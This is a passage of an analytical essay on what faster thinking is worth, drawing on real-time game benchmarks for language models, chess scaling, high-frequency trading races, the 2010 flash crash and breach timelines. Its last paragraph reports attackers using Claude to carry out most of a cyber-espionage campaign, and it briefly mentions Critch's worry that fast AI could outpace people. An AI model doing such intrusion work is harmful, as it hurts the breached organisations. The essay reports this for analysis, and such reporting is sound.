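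### A dog with a thousand years to think

Vinge doubted that speed alone would ever give a dog a human insight, but added in parentheses that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. The aside distinguishes giving a mind more time to think from changing how it thinks.

Quality of thought is defined here by what a mind can work out with unlimited time, so speed can't directly improve it. But a fast mind may meet a deadline it would otherwise have missed, which looks just like better thinking to someone timing it. It may also use the extra time to change itself, by learning, inventing methods or rebuilding its own machinery.

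Deadlines matter most when a mind can search for a solution through repeated attempts. Suppose a person has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem in a day's work, each day's attempt is independent, and a correct solution is easy to recognise. A mind at k = 1,000 makes a thousand such attempts in one day, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63 per cent. After five days it is above 99 per cent. But if each attempt has no chance of success, more attempts don't help, and that is how Vinge sees the dog. Much of the dispute is over whether a mind's chance of having a certain idea is zero or only small.

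Recognising the solution matters just as much. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and the check accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred. A thousand attempts then yield about one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass. Ten thousand attempts yield about ten right and a hundred wrong, so an accepted answer is no more likely to be right than before. AI may have advanced so quickly in mathematics because a proof can be checked line by line. Breen (2026) tried to solve historical puzzles with the latest models and, in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, rates a clear way to prove or disprove an answer as the most important condition for success.

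Searching through many candidates can outperform a great deal of human thought when there is a good way to check each one. In 2025, Quanta Magazine reported that an AI program for designing physics experiments had found a way to make LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive. Thousands of people had thought deeply about the observatory for 40 years and missed it. The program could calculate how well each candidate would perform, so it could try a very large number of bad ideas and still find a good one.

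The other argument for speed is that learning accumulates. People who lived ten thousand years ago had brains much like ours but no calculus, because they lacked the writing, notation and technique that later generations built up. A fast human mind could build some of that alone. It would also recover from mistakes sooner. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, recounts how Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the equations of general relativity by 1913, then dropped them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravitational fields. It took two years to correct the mistake. If that time was spent entirely on thinking, Einstein and Grossmann at k = 100 would have corrected it in about a week.

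A very fast mind might not be able to endure so much subjective time. One reader of Yudkowsky's story objected that an Einstein who saw one picture every ten years would go mad, and Vinge guessed that a human-like mind sped up a million times would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At that speed, the mind would experience three weeks as more than 50,000 years.

But some ideas may not fit into a given mind, however fast it runs. For example, Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained a network of the type used for language models on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when they trained it further to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each slice of the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), traced part of the problem to how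 the network represented space. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began by treating neighbouring bins as unrelated, so it never got a reliable measure of distance, which the law of gravity requires. Training on more data brought diminishing returns, but cutting the number of bins to 128 made a large difference.

Liu and colleagues then changed how many past positions the network could use. With a long record, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done, but when limited to the last few positions, it computed forces, as Newton did. This is a very small-scale version of Vinge's rewired dog, because a change of design achieved what more training had not.

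Zahavy thinks today's language models face a similar barrier in science. A model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions, but it could not have come up with those assumptions. Newton's theory matched observations almost perfectly, and astronomers explained the one known discrepancy, in Mercury's orbit, by an undiscovered planet called Vulcan, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* compares ordinary diagnosis, in which a doctor picks from known diseases, with inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words. Zahavy believes that inventing such a cause requires something like Einstein's ability to imagine how it feels to fall.

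This argument concerns one way of building a mind, and recent results give some reason to doubt it. In May 2026, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers this real conceptual progress because the system introduced small new abstractions, though it built them from ideas already in the literature.

People are much less limited than dogs, because they can use notation to reason about things they can't picture. Mathematicians do this with spaces of more than three dimensions, and Bernhard Riemann worked out his curved geometries decades before Einstein needed them. If there are ideas that no human mind could reach in any amount of time, nobody can give an example, because describing such an idea would require having had it. So although the dog is good evidence that some minds have such limits,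 we can't infer much from it about where ours lie.

### What experiments could test

Reasoning alone can show that a faster mind has more time to think between observations, and that data cannot decide between two theories that predict it equally well. How much a mind with finite computing power can learn from a little data is an empirical question, and so is whether thinking longer keeps improving the results.

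In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911, to see whether it would arrive at general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes two early, similar attempts. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and told it about puzzling observations, such as the way light knocks electrons out of metal. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the quantum theory, but it mostly imitated the style of old physics books. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model with a 1930 cut-off that could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because its training data included later knowledge from misdated and badly scanned documents.

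These models are tiny compared with leading ones. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists 3.3 billion weights for Hla's model and 13 billion for the largest, the 1930 model, against a trillion for Kimi K2.6. *Introducing talkie*, which announced the 1930 model, includes plans for a much bigger one. The failures so far are weak evidence of what a leading model could do with the same books.

Success would not confirm the claim about the falling apple either, because a library from 1911 contains the results of centuries of careful experiments. A closer test would use short films of a simulated world with invented laws, which no model could have read about. Experimenters would show the model the same films each time but vary how long it could think, then ask it to predict what would happen in situations the films didn't show. If its predictions kept improving with more thought, that would support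 Yudkowsky's view. If they levelled off and improved again only once the model could choose its own experiments, that would support titotal's view.

One way to test Vinge's question is to run the same model for ten, a hundred and a thousand times as long, first with no way to keep what it learns, and then with permission to take notes, write tools and retrain itself. Comparing the two would show how much of the gain comes from time alone.

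One way to test Critch's comparison of people to plants is to measure how much preparation helps the slower side. Two teams could play the same war game. The fast team would have a hundred times as long to think about each move, and the slow team would have a month beforehand to set up automatic defences and standing orders. If the slow team did no better with that month than without it, people would resemble plants in the way that Critch fears.

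## When the quicker player wins: evidence from games

*High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes a robot hand at the University of Tokyo that beats people at rock-paper-scissors every time. A camera checks the shape of the player's hand every 2 milliseconds. Software finds a fingertip, scans along a line just beside it and counts the changes between black and white to work out how many fingers the player is holding out. The player needs about 60 milliseconds to form a sign. The robot's hand starts moving about 30 milliseconds after the player's and finishes within another 30, so the two signs appear almost together and the player can't see that the robot chose second.

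In *Japanese robot wins Rock, Paper, Scissors every time*, McLeod (2013) describes an earlier version of the robot and says that it has to cheat. Its whole strategy is to answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, which requires no thinking. In a fair game, someone who chooses at random loses only a third of the rounds on average, however intelligent the opponent is. The robot wins every round because it sees the player's choice before making its own. People can't do this because their average reaction time, about 231 milliseconds, is almost four times as long as the whole gesture. The robot would have no advantage if both players wrote down their choices and then compared them.

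Speed helps the robot by letting it act before a person can react. In chess, a player gains nothing by moving early, but a faster thinker can look further ahead in the same amount of clock time. The two cases need separate evidence because a player may be quick enough to act in time and still have too little time to think well.

### Action age

The answer to an exam question is equally good whether the student took ten minutes over it or fifty. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, express this as a reward that depends only on the action and on what the player knew when choosing it. In a fight or a market, the reward depends on the state of the world when the action lands:

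r = Σ<sub>t</sub> R(a<sub>t+Δ</sub> | E<sub>t+Δ</sub>)

Here t is the moment when the player observes the world, Δ is the time the player takes to decide, a is the action and E is the state of the environment. R gives the reward for that action in that state, and the sum runs over all the player's actions. Slowness lowers the reward only if the world changes while the player is deciding, in a way that makes the action wrong.

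*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term action age for the time between observing the world and the resulting action taking effect, including any wait after the player has decided. In one of the paper's games of Snake, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. A model saw a position in which turning left was safe, but took 824 milliseconds to choose that turn. By then the snake had moved down, and the left turn took it into fatal decoy food.

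Some differences in speed have no effect, because the snake can turn only when it moves. If the model receives the board just after a move, replies after 100 and 600 milliseconds both take effect at the next move, so they have the same action age and the same result. A reply after 700 milliseconds takes effect one move later.

### Speed bought with quality

People who want a faster model often have to accept a worse one. Kang and colleagues measured this tradeoff in Qwen2.5, a family of language models, using versions with 1.5 to 14 billion weights (1.5B to 14B). The larger versions make better decisions but take longer. The team could also speed up any version by running some of its layers with 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, but this made it somewhat less accurate.

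In one experiment the models traded shares in Nvidia and Amazon, starting with $10,000 and using second-by-second prices from 5 August 2024. Whenever the gap between buying and selling prices passed 2 per cent, the simulation prompted the models for a decision, and those that answered sooner got better prices.

| Model | Response time | Gain or loss over the day |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, partly 4-bit | 713 ms | +26.5% |
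| 14B, 8-bit | 801 ms | +23.1% |
| 14B, 16-bit | 1,302 ms | +17.2% |
| 7B, 16-bit | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7B, partly 4-bit | 386 ms | −7.3% |
| 7B, 8-bit | 394 ms | −12.9% |

The 14B model earned more as it got faster, but only up to a point. When the team compressed it further, cutting its response time to 623 milliseconds, its gain fell to 12.9 per cent, and at 558 milliseconds it earned nothing. Every version of the 7B model answered sooner than the best 14B version and lost money. A trader who misreads the market gains little from a better price, and faster decisions may only speed up the losses.

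The pattern matters more than the exact figures. Kang and colleagues chose the rule for how prices worsened with delay, so the simulation can't measure how much speed is worth in a real market, where firms compete over far shorter times. The models also traded only two stocks on one day, and the team reported the best compression setting it found for each.

The same models then played Street Fighter, a one-on-one fighting game. A 3B model that answered in 195 milliseconds came first, with a rating of 5.99. A 7B model that took 354 milliseconds was rated 2.33, and a 1.5B model, the quickest of the six leading entries at 142 milliseconds, was rated −1.25. The best player was smaller than the best trader because Street Fighter requires less strategy than trading and delay does more harm.

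Each movement of a character takes about 200 milliseconds, so the game can use at most five decisions a second. To find the best balance between speed and decision quality, Kang and colleagues compressed the 3B model in steps and had each version fight the original, which took 349 milliseconds per decision. The compressed model won 72.5 per cent of its fights at 222 milliseconds, 80 per cent at 200, 62.5 per cent at 192, 12.5 per cent at 178 and none at 153. If each figure comes from 40 fights, as in the main experiment, the rise from 72.5 to 80 per cent is only three extra wins and could be luck, but the fall from 80 per cent to zero is far too large to be explained that way. Below 200 milliseconds, further compression kept making the model's decisions worse, and the extra speed didn't help because the characters couldn't move any faster.

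### Games that keep running

Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model that took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a decision model that took about half a second. Jev rates the choices it receives instead of writing out an answer. Both played six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, from text descriptions of what was happening. A score of 100 meant reaching a fixed target, such as clearing 260 lines in Tetris.

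The researchers ran the same tasks with the game paused while the model thought, and with the game running at normal speed, 1.5 times normal speed and twice normal speed. In a running game, the model's last command stayed in force while it decided on the next one. The table gives the average over the six kinds of game.

| Game clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused during thinking | 43.9 | 28.3 |
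| Normal speed | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times normal | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| 2 times normal | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol was better at five of the six games when they were paused, but worse at all six at normal speed. In Snake, it typically took 14 seconds to answer, and the snake made 21 moves in that time, so the model would have to respond about 21 times faster to keep up with every move.

Speeding up a game has the same effect as slowing down the player. Doubling the speed of the games halved Jev's score but hardly changed GPT-6.1-sol's, which was already close to zero. Small changes in response time matter most to a player who is barely keeping up.

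Once a model was fast enough to take part, its score depended mainly on how good its decisions were. Ten of the models in the study answered in less than a second on average, and their scores ranged from 1.7 to 16.6. The quickest took 0.25 seconds and scored 7.4, while the highest scorer took 0.82 seconds.

The researchers then had the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, help the fast one, Jev, by writing short instructions before play. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures and tried other moves from saved positions in paused or slowed games. One of its instructions for Mario was to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev tested the drafts at full speed, GPT-6.1-sol revised them, and the researchers kept a new set only if it raised Jev's score on separate tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average on tasks that neither model had practised rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six kinds of game.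 The new average was not far below the 28.3 that Jev had scored without instructions when the games waited for it.

Studying the failures did not help by itself. Instructions that GPT-6.1-sol, the slow model, wrote without any practice left Jev's score at 13.1. Adding only the slow model's practice gave 14.1, and adding only Jev's gave 13.1. One round with both raised the score to 19.4. The slow model had to discover what would have worked, and Jev had to find out whether it could carry out the advice in time.

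The same instructions doubled the average score of another fast model, StartLux 4B, from 12.2 to 25.1. They improved a larger version of StartLux at four games but made it worse at the other two. All this preparation was for games the models would play again, with fixed rules and positions the teacher could replay. An opponent who invents new tactics would be harder to prepare for, and many real situations do not allow a second attempt.

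### Slow opponents and fixed hazards

Slowness is less of a disadvantage when a player's opponents are slow too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, built a shooting game in which four characters either fight one another or work together to collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. One version waits for every model to answer. Another advances every 40 milliseconds, and a character does nothing if its model has no new command ready. The table gives scores between 0 and 1. In the fights, three-quarters of the score comes from defeating opponents and a quarter from surviving.

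| Model | Median response | Fighting: waiting, then live | Cooperating: waiting, then live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.82, 0.54 | 0.78, 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.54, 0.33 | 0.31, 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 s | 0.18, 0.21 | 0.05, 0.00 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.1 s | 0.09, 0.12 | 0.06, 0.00 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.07, 0.11 | 0.05, 0.00 |

Live play hurt the two strongest models in the fights, while the two small, fast ones held steady or improved slightly. The small models were playing at about the level of a player that chose its commands at random, which in another set of matches scored 0.09 when the game waited and 0.12 live. They had little skill to lose to delay, and they did a little better once the strong models were shooting less accurately, so their results don't show that speed protected them.

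Gemini-3.1 Pro was the slowest of the five and still won the live fights comfortably. It kept about two-thirds of its score in the fights but only a twentieth of its score in the cooperative game. Its opponents in the fights were other models, which were either slow themselves or bad at the game. In the cooperative game it faced turrets, which fire at the same rate however long the players take to think.

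To isolate the effect of delay, Wang and colleagues held back the answers of one model, Qwen-3.5 27B, as it fought bots that followed fixed rules in a game that advanced every 250 milliseconds. The average number of opponents it defeated fell from 0.63 with no added delay to 0.48 with a quarter of a second, 0.08 with one second and zero with three. Its decisions were as good as before, so the delay must have caused the fall. But the delayed model also gave fewer commands, and its character stood still between them. The share of steps with a new command fell from 74 to 8 per cent. Slowness would probably matter less in a game that let players give longer orders, such as "run to that wall and stay behind it".

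Wang and colleagues gave Gemini-3.1 Pro a memory and several rounds of thought before each action, which raised its typical response time from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. These additions improved its cooperative play when the game waited for each action, but helped only slightly when the game advanced every 250 milliseconds. When it advanced every 40 milliseconds, the model did better without them.

The bots again showed that preparation can make up for weak thinking. They respond almost instantly, using rules the researchers wrote in advance. In a tournament with larger open models, a bot scored 0.25 in the fights when the game waited, compared with 0.45 for Qwen-3.5 27B and 0.43 for Gemma-4 31B. In live play at 40 milliseconds, the bot scored 0.31 and both models fell to 0.25. Practice can have a similar effect on a model. After 30,000 training steps in a version of the single-player game that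 waited for it, Gemma-4 E4B improved from 0 to 0.14 in live play at 250 milliseconds, although it responded no faster than before.

Many tasks are much less urgent than a gunfight. When the same team made a building game and a cooking game run in real time, Gemini-3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 45 to 40 per cent in the building game and stayed at 55 per cent in the cooking game. In the shooting game it fell from 70 to 5 per cent.

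### Reaction limits on earlier programs

Some designers have slowed their game-playing programs so that a win would show better strategy and not just quicker reactions. OpenAI Five, which played the team battle game Dota 2, originally reacted in about 80 milliseconds. In 2018 OpenAI raised this to about 200 milliseconds, close to a person's reaction time, and in 2019 the program beat the reigning world champions two games to none.

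In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar, its program for the war game StarCraft II, had beaten two professional players. AlphaStar took about 350 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and on average it gave fewer commands per minute than the professionals did. Critics objected that it could still give bursts of perfectly aimed commands at the decisive moments of a battle, faster than any person could. DeepMind then limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, and the new version still ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. The limits did not remove every mechanical advantage, since a program never clicks in the wrong place, but neither version depended on superhuman reaction times.

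### More thought before the same deadline

When two chess players have equal time on their clocks, one who thinks k times as fast as the other can do k times as much thinking on each move. Researchers can measure how much this helps by playing two copies of a chess program against each other and giving one copy more time.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player is rated D points above another, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The expected score is 60 per cent with a lead of 70 points, 76 per cent with 200 and 91 per cent with 400. An average club player has about 1,500 points.

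A traditional chess program looks ahead, and each additional move multiplies the number of positions it has to examine, so multiplying its speed only adds to the depth of its search. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) recounts experiments by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, whose program Belle gained about 200 rating points for each extra move by one side that it looked ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that ten times as much computing power went with 242 more points, or about 73 per doubling. Some of that gain may be due to software, which also improved over the period.

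At that rate, a thousandfold advantage in speed (k = 1,000) would be worth about 730 points. An average club player who gained that much would be well above the 2,000 points typical of national-level players, and would expect to score more than 98 per cent against an ordinary club player. A program rated 242 points below its opponent would need ten times the speed to match it.

The gain from extra time also shrinks as play improves. In figures discussed on the TalkChess forum in 2016 (*Doubling of time control*), the first doubling of a program's time added 144 rating points and the next added 133. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a modern program that plays at 1,658 points without searching ahead and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches before each move. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points, or about 41 per doubling. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what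 is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, estimates that a doubling once added about 70 points and now adds almost nothing for the top programs.

Part of this decline occurs because strong programs draw many of their games, which keeps their Elo ratings close together. Contributors to another TalkChess discussion, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, say the gain per doubling declines much less when draws are left out. This suggests that longer thinking still improves the moves, though better moves are of little use to a player who needs to win if the game still ends in a draw.

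Thinking longer can also fail to make up for judging positions less well. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* compares its program with a much smaller network trained to imitate it. The small network reached 2,873 points with 100,000 searches per move, while the full program reached about 3,114 with 10,000. The small network takes less time per search, so the two were not compared at equal speed.

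Hidden information also limits what a player can learn by thinking longer. In Fog of War chess, players can see only the squares that their own pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program that plays this game better than any person. Obscuro keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen. The list usually holds no more than a million positions, but that is too many to analyse in depth on every move, so Obscuro analyses a random sample of at most a few hundred. With more time it could analyse more of them, but it still couldn't work out which one is the real position by thinking alone.

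### How long a fast mind should think

In most real contests, a player has to balance the two effects, since more thought improves an action but also makes it older. A simple model shows how the balance changes with k. Suppose that h seconds of human thinking give a chance of 1 − e<sup>−h</sup> of finding the right action, which is 63 per cent after one second and 95 per cent after three. Suppose also that the situation may change at any moment, so that an action of age A is still relevant with probability e<sup>−A</sup>. If seeing and moving take a seconds however fast the mind is, the action age is h/k + a, and the chance of success is

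(1 − e<sup>−h</sup>) × e<sup>−(h/k + a)</sup>

This is highest when h = ln(1 + k). The table uses a = 0.2.

| k | Best amount of thinking, in human seconds | Chance of finding the right action | Chance that it is still relevant | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 50% | 41% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 91% | 64% | 59% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% | 78% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 81% | 81% |

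The first tenfold increase in thinking speed nearly triples the chance of success, but the third adds only four percentage points. Faster thinking cannot raise the chance above 82 per cent, because the situation may change during the 0.2 seconds spent seeing and moving. At k = 100, halving that delay raises the chance to 86 per cent, which is more than infinitely fast thinking could achieve with the full delay.

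Poor judgement can cancel the benefit of speed. If a mind at k = 100 has a blind spot that makes three in ten of its otherwise correct choices wrong, its chance of success falls from 77 to 54 per cent, and a sounder mind at k = 10 would do better.

Preparation has the same effect in the formula as speed. If a person has practised enough to need only a tenth of the usual thinking, the chance of success rises from 20 to 59 per cent, as it would at k = 10. In a situation the practice did not cover, the person's chance is again 20 per cent, while a mind at k = 10 still has a 59 per cent chance.

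## Races in markets and computer networks

A person could watch the games in which language models competed, even when the models were too slow to keep up, but contests in markets and computer networks can be too fast for a person to follow. Programs that trade shares compete over millionths of a second, and criminals who break into a company's network may spread through it before anyone there has read the first alert. Both contests have run for years with money at stake, and the competitors in each have spent heavily on being faster.

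### A trade worth fifty dollars

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell something, and makes its money from the difference between the two prices. Suppose one offers to buy 1,000 shares in a fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at $100.00 each, and to sell 1,000 at $100.02. The shares are worth about $100.01, so the firm earns a cent a share, or $10, when an ordinary investor accepts either offer.

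Then the price of S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value depends on the same index, jumps in Chicago. The fund's shares are now worth $100.07, and the offer to sell at $100.02 is out of date. Ten firms see the jump at almost the same moment. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and the other nine send orders to accept it.

The exchange handles these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody gains or loses. If one of the orders arrives first, the firm that sent it gets 1,000 shares for five cents less than they are worth, and the market maker loses $50, which is what it earns on five ordinary trades.

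Economists call this latency arbitrage, which means taking a profit so obvious that getting it depends mainly on speed, not on knowing more than other firms. If all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker cancels in time in only one of every ten jumps, so it loses an average of $45 per jump. To cover that loss, it sets its buying and selling prices further apart, and ordinary investors pay more to trade.

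### What the races are worth

Exchange records usually show only trades and orders that succeeded, so the losers of a race are missing from them. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) instead used about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including those that failed. The messages covered 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two traders tried to take the same offer at nearly the same time, or one tried to take it while another tried to cancel it, and some succeeded while others failed.

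The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. An average human reaction takes more than 20,000 times as long. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's but won because the time the exchange's computers take to process a message varies slightly.

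An average race was worth about £2, and one in five showed a loss when Aquilina and colleagues checked the price a second later. But races made up 22 per cent of the trading in FTSE 100 shares, and the researchers put their total value at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. They extrapolated the world figure from nine weeks of London data to markets they did not observe, and under other definitions of a race it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. It excludes futures, bonds and currencies.

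Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and accounted for 87 per cent of the losses, so they were mostly racing one another. Their great speed let them compete, but it didn't let any of them win reliably.

In a 2013 paper that they sent to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim followed the opportunity described above, between S&P 500 futures and a fund tracking the index. A typical price gap lasted 97 milliseconds before somebody closed it in 2005, and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Despite this competition, the profit from each gap hardly changed, because it depends on how far the price jumps, and faster computers don't make prices jump less.

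If every firm became twice as fast, each would win about as often as before. But a firm that didn't buy faster equipment would drop out of the race, so the firms have to keep spending on microwave links between cities, undersea cables and even space on the roofs of exchanges.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Fast traders can also make a market fall faster than people can intervene. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss. The Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010) gives the official explanation that one firm had set out to sell $4.1 billion of E-Mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 on a day when investors were already nervous.

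FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the firm's program started selling at 2:32 and had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Fast traders were buying contracts and reselling them almost at once, largely to each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Trading was extremely heavy even though very few traders wanted to keep what they bought. Drum (2010) quotes official figures showing that the price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent between 2:41 and 2:45:27.

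At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and began to rise. The original seller's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the program stopping.

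CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to come in. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and buyers might have returned without the pause once the price was low enough. But trading in individual stocks had no such pause at the time, and a second crisis began there at about 2:45, in which some shares sold for a penny. This contrast supports the company's account, although an individual stock normally has far fewer buyers than the E-Mini.

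Five seconds is about 20 human reaction times, enough for a person to notice that trading has stopped but hardly enough to find out why. Programs probably placed many of the orders that arrived during the pause. They needed the pause too, because it let buyers' orders build up before anyone traded against them.

### Speed bumps, batch auctions and circuit breakers

Exchanges and regulators have three main ways to change what speed is worth. One is a speed bump, which delays messages entering the exchange. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. If a bump delays every message equally, the messages arrive in the same order and the same firm wins. A bump makes a difference only when something can skip it. For example, IEX's own computers can update the prices of certain orders while an incoming order is still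 in the coil.

Some other designs delay orders that accept an offer but not cancellations. With a delay of 350 microseconds, the market maker in the example above could be 300 microseconds slower than all its rivals and still cancel in time. It could also withdraw its offer from an ordinary investor whose order was already on the way, which is the main objection to this design. Aquilina and colleagues list five speed bumps that exchanges proposed between 2015 and 2019, and find no broad agreement among regulators about what to do.

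Budish and his co-authors prefer frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then completes all possible trades together at a single price. A lead of 10 microseconds matters only if the price jumps in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens with one jump in 10,000. Even then, the nine rivals have to compete on price instead of speed, by outbidding one another for the market maker's shares. Each would pay almost $100.07, so the auction price rises to about that level and the market maker loses almost nothing.

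Batching orders into auctions makes small differences in speed worthless, but large differences still matter. If a market held ten auctions a second, a person would miss two before pressing a button.

From their London data, Aquilina and colleagues calculate that trading would cost investors 17 per cent less in a market without latency arbitrage. This is the ratio of the profits from races, about 0.005 per cent of the value of all other trading, to what investors pay to trade immediately, a little over 0.03 per cent. The estimate comes from theory and trading records rather than a trial, and it depends on market makers passing on their savings. Many stock exchanges already open and close the day with a single-price auction. Using these auctions all day would take billions of dollars from the firms that win the races, which gives those firms a strong reason to oppose the change.

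A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading in a market after a large price movement. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 American regulators approved a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Five minutes is long enough for people to read the news and telephone each other. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an official advisory committee thought that the five-second pause in May had worked well but that such a pause could be too short after a major news event.

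A halt can also start a race. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The markets fell that far on the rule's first day and again on its fourth, when they closed within half an hour of opening. Many observers blamed the rule, because investors who saw the limit approaching hurried to sell before trading stopped. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

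### Clocks in computer security

Many breaches begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that gives outsiders access or control they shouldn't have. The program's maker releases a patch, which every organisation using the program then has to install. Attackers who know about the flaw try to exploit it before they do. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 per cent of breaches start this way. For the first time in the 19 years of the company's annual report, that is more than start with stolen passwords and other credentials.

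The table compares attackers' times in 2025 with defenders' times. The figures for exploitation, handover and detection come from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of break-ins that Google's security company Mandiant investigated. The time to spread comes from the security company CrowdStrike (2026). The two patching times come from *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) and CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

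| Side | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | From a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw (mean) | −7 days |
| Attacker | From first entry to handing access to another group (median) | 22 seconds |
| Attacker | From first entry to spreading within the network (average) | 29 minutes |
| Defender | From an intruder's entry to detection (median) | 14 days |
| Defender | From detecting a flaw to closing it (median) | 9 days |
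| Defender | To fix a flaw fully, if attackers already use it (median) | 43 days |

The minus sign in the first row means that, on average, attackers started using a flaw a week before its patch came out. No organisation could have stopped those early attacks by patching faster, since there was no patch yet to install.

The 22-second gap is due more to planning than to fast thinking. In 2022, more than eight hours typically passed between a break-in and the handover to a second criminal group. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) suggests that the groups now work together from the start, with the first installing its partner's tools during the break-in so that the partner has access almost immediately.

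Not all intruders hurry. The fastest criminals CrowdStrike recorded spread through a network in 27 seconds, but spies typically stayed hidden for 122 days. A thief who wants a ransom gains by acting before anyone can respond, whereas a spy who wants to keep collecting documents has to stay unnoticed. This also complicates the comparison between the 29-minute spreading time and the 14-day detection time, because the spreading time covers only criminals, while the detection time includes long spying operations that raise it.

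Patching has become harder mainly because there is more of it. Abbasi's company, Qualys, tracked flaws that attackers are already using, as recorded on an official American list. Four weeks after a flaw joined the list, 35 per cent of the affected installations were still unpatched in 2025, compared with 27 per cent the year before. The median time to patch one stayed at nine days, but the number of cases rose from 296 million to 527 million. Qualys sells software for this work, so it has a commercial reason to call for more automation. Verizon also suggests in its report that the figures may reflect a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that depends on people to sort the flaws, approve the changes and wait for a suitable time to make them.

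### How AI has changed the clocks

Verizon reports that attackers using AI have cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. AI did not necessarily cause most of the break-ins in these figures. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) says Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws more to slow patching than to AI.

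Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which attackers used Claude to break into organisations and collect their data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions. At the operation's peak, the model made thousands of requests, often several a second. If those percentages measured working time, and people did their part no faster than before, the campaign could have been at most five to ten times as fast as one run entirely by people.

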